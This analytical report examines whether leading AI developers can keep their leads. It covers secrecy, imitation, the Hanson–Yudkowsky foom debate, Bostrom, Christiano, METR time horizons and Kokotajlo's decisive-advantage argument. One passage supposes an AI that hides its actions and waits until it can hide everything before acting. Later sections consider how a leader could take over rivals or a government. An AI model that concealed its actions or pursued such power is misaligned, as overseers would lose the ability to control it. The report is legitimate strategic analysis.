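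Secrecy may even encourage people to leave. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. But current and former staff also mentioned cash-heavy offers from rivals, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, so the rules may have played only a small part.

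The same data give some support to the other side. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. If knowledge moves with people, more has been moving into these two companies than out of them. Someone who leaves also takes only their own knowledge, which goes out of date. A leading model may depend on hundreds of small decisions about data, training problems and software, much as commercial optimisation solvers depend on hundreds of refinements that outsiders have not matched after years.

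*The Hidden AI Frontier* expects the gap between internal and public systems to widen, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research has good reason to keep that AI to itself. *Beware delaying public deployment* worries that delaying releases for safety testing could also widen the gap, and tentatively recommends that developers delay a release only if they also slow down their internal progress. Even a constant delay would matter more if progress sped up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that employees' two months of extra information could then cover far more progress than it does today.

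Theft could erase any lead gained through secrecy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that foreign adversaries have strong reasons to steal internal models. A thief who copied the weights would have the model's abilities at once, without learning how it was trained. The longer a company keeps a model internal, the more a thief stands to gain, so secrecy can extend a lead only for as long as the company can protect the model from theft.

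For advances that rivals know about, the existing evidence weighs against the claim that secrecy has made leads longer, because the leading laboratories have matched one another within months while publishing very little. There is almost no evidence either way for advances that rivals do not know about.

Dated records of internal models would help most. If companies told a regulator or auditor when they first had each model and how it scored, even a year late, researchers could calculate real leads. If those leads grew while the leads between public models held steady, that would show that the leaders were gaining ground in secret. Researchers could also compare how long rivals take to match restricted and public models. If rivals repeatedly took longer to match the Mythos models than equally advanced public ones, limiting access would be slowing them down. A third test is whether the gap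 closes when senior staff move to rivals. If it soon did, the leaders' advantage would have been mostly in what their staff knew. Otherwise, it would more likely be in the data, software and computers the staff left behind.

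## What has fast imitation been taken to show about AI takeoff?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought rivals would pick up most of each other's advances, so nobody would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve itself would have no need to share. Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano later made their own arguments about how closely rivals follow a leader. Parts of all these arguments can now be compared with what has happened since.

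### Hanson's case for shared progress

The dispute was over what Yudkowsky called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, "a fast, local increase in capability". In his account, the increase takes weeks or hours and leaves the AI far smarter than anything else around.

In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small features that developers can add or copy one at a time. He imagines developers who follow common standards, share content and compete for customers. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. He argues that most technologies begin in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that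 share.

A project could still pull ahead if architecture mattered enough. Hanson considers twenty deep insights that each double a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thinks is far too little for one system to take over the world. He also sees no sign in AI research of so many powerful insights in a row.

The history of software supports Hanson's view that progress comes mostly in small steps. Stockfish's developers, for example, accept changes worth about 1 Elo. But developers don't have to share small advances. Commercial optimisation solvers also consist of hundreds of small improvements, and their lead has lasted partly because outsiders cannot see them all. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends mainly on developers sharing their advances.

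In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson added that an innovation usually helps a firm only within its own industry. Google's software gave it a large advantage over its competitors, but a small one relative to the world economy. This point fits language models less well, because one improvement in training can raise a model's ability in mathematics, programming and hacking at once.

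Hanson was also arguing against a more extreme scenario than the present one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". The leading AI developers are now large companies, so they would need a smaller jump to outgrow everyone else.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so they would effectively think in different languages. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games for a new program, but not another program's understanding of chess.

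He expected code improvements to be equally hard to transfer. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design, so its improvements, and any further improvements they made possible, would stay with it. An AI able to adapt another's improvements would already be capable of AI research, and he expected takeoff to start before many such AIs existed.

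The claim about incompatible designs has held up badly. Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, much as Hanson's argument about standards would suggest. Models with different designs can also learn from each other's outputs. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller Qwen models using only text, and Stockfish's network learned from Leela's evaluations.

Hanson was wrong on another point when he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models get most of their knowledge in roughly this way. But their data are human writing, and Hanson did say that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know.

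Two of Yudkowsky's other points do not depend on incompatible designs. A developer can keep an improvement to itself even if every rival could use it. And even if AIs shared everything with each other, they could still leave humans behind, because people cannot install the improvements in their own brains. Fast imitation between developers is not evidence against this second point.

### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

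Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's Go program favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. He wrote that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not pull far ahead, because it would need components from many other companies. He argued that AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than such a system, and that if nobody else could build it, the reason had to be Google's special chips, DeepMind's concentrated expertise, or both.

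Volunteers had code for a replica within days, but they took far longer to train a strong network than Facebook, which had plenty of chips. So Yudkowsky was largely right that hardware held others back, but DeepMind's expertise delayed a well-equipped rival by months at most.

He also observed that Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing humans in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. The replications do not contradict this. A field can therefore advance abruptly even if rivals soon match the developer responsible.

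Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like earlier methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. Software engineers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he doubted that one more tool would let a team outperform the world across the whole range of economic tasks. He accepted that it would be hard to prove either view wrong.

### Bostrom's technology races

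Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates how far apart leading AI projects might be by looking at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
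| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median lag is 20 months, somewhat longer than GPT-4's public lead of 12 months. As with AI models, the lags depend on what counts as a match. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet two-stage bomb of November 1955 better than the 1953 test in the table. The one-month lag for spaceflight counts Alan Shepard's flight as the match, but that flight did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

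Bostrom calls imitation a headwind that slows the leader and helps followers. But he says a follower, like a racing cyclist riding behind others, benefits only while it stays close. A follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them. In a small example from distillation, the smallest Qwen student model kept much less of R1's ability on hard science questions than the largest did.

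He also doubts that lags can fall to zero. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can see everything its rival does.

Whether a lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades. A project four months behind the leader would miss a fast takeoff entirely, but would go through almost all of a slow one alongside the leader.

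A takeoff of intermediate speed could favour the leader if progress is uneven. Bostrom supposes that a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI was doing most of the work of improving itself. The rival would have been only six months behind throughout, so measuring how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level would have given no warning.

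### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also took Hanson's side in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the book *Superintelligence*. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, the team would account for only a modest fraction of world output.

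Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that building a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than building the thing itself, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That earlier AI would speed up economic growth and strengthen armies nearly as much. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Whoever then built the extremely powerful AI would do so in a world already full of powerful AI, and that world would be much harder to dominate.

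The argument supports the claim that a weaker system will exist more directly than the claim that a rival will own it. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the conclusion. It describes a stronger view, which people often cite Christiano to support, that other projects will always be only slightly behind and that coalitions will restrain the leader. That view also requires advances to spread between projects.

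GPT-4 illustrates how progress within one company can be much smoother than the gap between companies suggests. OpenAI had built weaker models before GPT-4, but rivals were still far behind two months after its release. Since then, rivals have usually been closer to the leader, as the stronger view predicts.

### Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors but denies that they must have had nearly as much effect as the breakthrough itself. He argues that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but it produced no useful power at that point. He also asks where to find a company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

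His second objection is that an AI's behaviour could change sharply at thresholds in the world, even if its abilities had grown smoothly. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, but a slightly better one that could hide everything might act.

Finally, he argues that an AI that improves itself is unlike any earlier technology, because people have never been able to read their own source code, copy themselves and experiment on the copies. Christiano responds to the huge difference between chimpanzees and humans mainly by arguing that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make useful products at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a modest change in design can improve abilities across a very wide range of tasks.

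AI research does have thresholds of the kind he describes. Kimi K3 was only a few months behind on general benchmarks, but a system built on it solved none of First Proof's research problems, while GPT-6 Astra solved most of them. A model slightly below the threshold may be almost useless to someone who needs a proof. But Anthropic and Google produced major mathematical results within two months of OpenAI's release, so OpenAI was not the only company above the threshold for long.

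In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as evidence against smooth progress (Christiano and Yudkowsky 2021). This program learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors, in an area where DeepMind had invested heavily. Academics outside DeepMind built it on the company's published work. If EfficientZero was a sudden jump, it supports Yudkowsky on abruptness, but it also supports Hanson on sharing, because it helped outsiders overtake a leader whose work they had used.

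### Arguments from today's lags

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is still influential. An essay published by the Lowy Institute says that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to its author once he or she had learned the term. Recent writers draw different conclusions from the lags between current developers.

Nathan Lambert forecasts a steady lag for open-weight models, in which followers neither catch up nor drop out, and Anson Ho uses compute and distillation to explain why that might continue. Neither argument shows that the lag will stay harmless. Redwood Research warns that the same few months could cover far more progress once AI speeds up research. This is Bostrom's point about takeoff speed, applied to a current lag.

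### How similar are chess engines, SAT solvers and frontier AI?

Chess and SAT provide the clearest cases of fast imitation, but their developers work under unusual conditions.

| | Chess engines and SAT solvers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders test the leader's program? | Usually, on their own computers | Only after release, and often only through the developer's service |
| What does it cost to try an idea? | Often a few hours or days on ordinary processors | Anything from a small training run to many millions of dollars |
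| Does hiding an advance pay? | Very little for most developers | Potentially a great deal |
| Does the program help build its successor? | Somewhat, for instance by generating training data | Increasingly, by writing code and running experiments |

The first three differences should make leads longer in frontier AI. Rivals can use public benchmarks to see roughly how good a released model is, but learn little from them about how its developer made it. Developers can test some ideas with little compute, because small training runs can predict the results of large ones. But some faults appear only at scale, as Facebook found with ELF OpenGo.

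Commercial optimisation software is a better comparison in terms of secrecy and money, and its leads over open software have lasted for years. But AI companies' rivals have far more to spend than the developers of open solvers. They can also distil a model by training on its answers, whereas an optimal delivery schedule contains little information about how the solver found it.

The leads of GPT-4 and o1-preview are better evidence than any of these comparisons because they already reflect secrecy, high costs and large rewards. They rule out the idea that those conditions alone give a developer a lead of many years. But people still did most of the research in both cases, so these leads cannot show how long a lead would last once AI did most of it, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

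How much should short leads change someone's mind, then? Suppose a person thinks a local takeoff is as likely as not. They would expect short leads beforehand with a probability of 0.7 if such a takeoff is coming, and 0.9 if it isn't. After observing short leads, their estimate should be

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.44

These probabilities are only illustrative. Someone who relied on Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about incompatible designs should change their mind more, because that argument predicted much less sharing than has occurred. Someone who expects AI to transform research only near the end should barely change their mind.

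### Would a secret lead appear in the record?

A company that sells its product reveals its lead even if it hides the method. Rybka's developer and OpenAI both did this. If a developer uses an advance only internally, outsiders may see no evidence of it.

Bostrom gives an example from cryptography. Academics published two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key, in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had known them since the early 1970s, but Britain did not confirm this until 1997. A list of technological leads compiled in 1990 would have credited the academics and left out GCHQ's lead of several years. Still, the academics made the same discoveries despite GCHQ's secrecy, without any hint that they were possible.

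Hanson's argument against sudden AI takeover in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) has the same problem. He puts the probability of one such scenario at much less than 1 per cent, partly because a single project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. But he can count only the secrets that have come out, and historians have had far less time to uncover those of the 2020s than those of the 1970s.

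A large AI project would be hard to hide completely. Bostrom expected AI research to be difficult to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, but frontier developers now need huge data centres, which outsiders can see. An algorithmic advance would be easier to hide, because the data centre would look the same even if a better algorithm let the developer get twice as much from its chips.

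## When would a lead of a few months become a lasting advantage?

How much a four-month lead matters depends on how far AI advances in four months, so the same lead would mean a larger difference in ability if progress sped up. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by two to ten months, and the best closed rivals have usually trailed by less.

### A fixed lag under steady growth

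Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every *D* months, and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader's ability is then a constant multiple of the follower's:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

If ability doubles every four months and the follower stays four months behind, the leader is always twice as able, even though the absolute difference between them keeps growing.

The length of task that AI models can complete, which METR calls their time horizon, has doubled fairly regularly. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks to learn how long they take. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length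 at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

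As Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a four-month lag gives a ratio of

2^(4/3.6) = 2.2

and a nine-month lag gives 5.7. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, about the highest that METR has measured for a public model, a follower four months behind can manage tasks of about 12 hours, and one nine months behind can manage tasks of about 5 hours. Mozilla's slower estimate, a doubling every 5.5 months, would reduce the ratios to 1.7 and 3.1.

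### What does a ratio of 2.2 mean?

The curve converts a ratio of horizons into a difference in success rates:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^s)

The slope *s* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an illustrative slope of 1, the leader succeeds on 50 per cent of 27-hour tasks, a follower four months behind succeeds on 32 per cent, and one nine months behind succeeds on 15 per cent. If the model four months behind made two independent attempts at each task, at least one would succeed 53 per cent of the time, so a customer who can check the results might do nearly as well with that model. In practice, the second attempt would help less because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did.

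A ratio of 2.2 does not mean that the leader's model is 2.2 times as intelligent or its owner 2.2 times as powerful. Equal ratios don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

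The doubling time seems fairly reliable. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation that ErnestScribbler (2026) tried in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. For a four-month lag, that would keep the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's between about 2.0 and 2.4. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But an error that shifted every model's horizon by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged.

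A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If horizons for real work take twice as long to double as METR's, a four-month lead gives a horizon only 1.5 times as long.

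### What happens if progress speeds up?

Under steady growth, each doubling takes as long as the last. If AI increasingly improves AI, each doubling might instead take less time. In the simplest version, ability would become infinite at some date *T*. At an earlier time *t*, the leader's ability is proportional to 1/(T − t). The follower has the ability that the leader had *L* months earlier, 1/(T − t + L), so

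ratio = (T − t + L) / (T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t)

No real quantity can become infinite, so growth would hit some limit before *T*. The formula is still useful for the period before that limit, when each doubling takes half of the time left until *T*.

The next table compares a lag that stays at four months with one that shrinks in step with progress, so that it is always a third of the time remaining.

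| Months before *T* | Ratio with a fixed four-month lag | Shrinking lag | Ratio with the shrinking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 | 4 months | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2 months | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1 month | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 days | 1.3 |

With a fixed lag, the leader goes from slightly ahead to five times as able as the follower within eleven months, even though the follower stays the same number of months behind. With the shrinking lag, the ratio of their abilities does not grow. A lag could shrink like this if followers used the same AI tools as the leader to write code, run experiments and reconstruct the leader's methods.

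The evidence for such runaway growth is limited. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than runaway growth did. The frontier has risen faster since the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that this acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics.

Progress could also speed up once and then hold steady. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI research to go two to three times as fast once AI does all of it, even if the pace then stops increasing. He leaves open whether the pace would keep increasing, because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow everything down. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8, a rival that stayed four months behind would trail by a factor of roughly 5 to 10. If the lag shrank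 in proportion to the doubling time, the factor would stay at 2.2.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, which he described as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. His argument had three main steps:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to defeat the rest of the world. In naval warfare, for instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
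2. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and an AI company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. A single company leaks less than a whole economy, and it would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

He put the chance of such an advantage, given a soft takeoff, at more than 30 per cent.

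In January 2021 he withdrew the third step. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 12 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 3 ideas a month, the leader is four months ahead. If the rival's pace rises to 30 ideas a month, the same 12 ideas give the leader a lead of only 12 days, and it would need 120 ideas to stay four months ahead.

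Whether the leader can build up so many depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in seconds stays the same. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

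Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. When a reader asked whether the ability to prevail depends more on the lead in ideas than on the lead in time, he replied that it might. The distinction matters for the two cars because the gap in ideas grows while the gap in time stays the same. The time gap determines how long the leader can act before a rival has the same abilities, and the gap in ideas determines how much more the leader can do in the meantime.

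Paul Christiano objected to the original argument because a project needs computers, energy and other companies' technology, and one that sells nothing will soon have less money for these than one that trades. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a government could pay for several years of secrecy. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that a company can sell AI services without revealing how they work. Leading developers have since done this with closed models, although rivals can learn from the models' outputs.

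### Whose research does the leader's AI speed up?

The first good evidence on how much AI is speeding up a leader's research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Including models from other developers lowers the estimated speed-up to 1.4 times, which may mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

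Suppose that two developers each gain one point a month on some scale, which is close to the recent pace on the ECI, and that one is four points ahead. The leader's AI then doubles the leader's pace to two points a month. The next table shows the position a year later.

| When the rival's pace doubles | Gap in points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 4 | 2 months | 2 months |
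| Four months later, when its own AI reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 8 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Never | 16 | 8 months | 16 months |

The first row applies if the leader sells its best model and the rival uses it for research. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the second row applies, because the rival will have an equally good model of its own four months later. The third row applies only if the leader has something that keeps the rival from speeding up at all.

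*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through advances that spread from the leader. It defines catch-up time as how long the leader could stop work and still remain ahead, which corresponds to this report's forward-looking gap. In the model, how readily advances spread determines the catch-up time, while the leader's speed determines whether it stays ahead until the end of the takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models laboratories that learn mostly from their own AI and exchange little. They gradually diverge as small differences add up over successive rounds of improvement, though the model's parameters are only illustrative.

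According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Who has the compute?

Compute is the most plausible reason for a rival to end up in the third row. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She assumes that

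speed of discovery ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Training compute also contributes to progress and has not grown any faster, so better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. With the same compute for experiments, the labour needed rises with the square of that speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. She settles on about 10 times because researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

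Under the same formula, a rival with equal research labour but a tenth of the compute would make discoveries at

√(1/10) = 0.32

times the leader's speed. Even that may be too generous. AI researchers also run on computers, so if AI did all the research, the rival could have only a tenth of the labour as well. It would then make discoveries at a tenth of the leader's speed. This calculation leaves out everything the rival copies, and copying is how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute have managed to stay within months of them. They would have to copy far more if the leader's own discoveries came ten times as fast as theirs.

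A developer with a better model may attract more customers and spend the added revenue on chips, which would widen the compute gap and help it build the next model. Selling the model gives rivals a research tool and a source of training data, but withholding it costs revenue. A leader with a rich parent company or government backing could afford to withhold its best model for longer.

### Being ahead, earning more and prevailing over everyone

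A developer can be ahead without earning the most. Customers may prefer a cheaper model that is good enough, and a model that its developer uses only internally earns nothing directly. Earning the most also falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, which would require the developer to prevail over all its rivals combined, including governments.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's original argument noted that DeepMind was then spending about a billion dollars a year, roughly a hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would have had to double in size about 17 times to match the rest of the world. A company a hundred times as large would still need about ten doublings. Kokotajlo replied that size is a poor guide, because Hernán Cortés ruled Mexico within three years of landing despite having a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and population. Christiano accepted that a major world power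 could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

Recent writers disagree about whether a small lead in AI would become a lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI does the research, any gap "could only grow over time" and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. If the lag stays fixed, at most the first claim is right. In the second row of the table above, the gap in points doubles, but the follower still arrives four months later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims only that a fast enough feedback loop could end in a "strategic monopoly" lasting for years or indefinitely.

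*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overpower rivals who have today's AI, but not rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. It also argues that large leads are hard to get, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier and rivals can distil or steal a leader's model. The first argument is stronger because it still holds if AI research becomes much faster. The second would be weaker if the leader kept its best model secret and secure, because it relies partly on rivals having access to that model.

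Even a large lead in AI takes time to turn into power over others. Suppose a leader four months ahead needs two years to design and build weapons that could defeat every rival. The follower would have equally good AI for 20 of those 24 months, and could use it to build weapons or defences of its own. If the leader needs only two months, the follower's AI arrives too late. Building factories and testing weapons is slow, which gives followers time to catch up, unless AI speeds up that work too.

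A leader might also use its four-month lead to hold rivals back instead of defeating them. Kokotajlo notes that companies with a technological lead often lobby for rules that make it harder for others to compete. He imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism strengthened by AI, rather than by fighting it. The company would not need factories to do this, and it would then have a state's resources to extend its lead.
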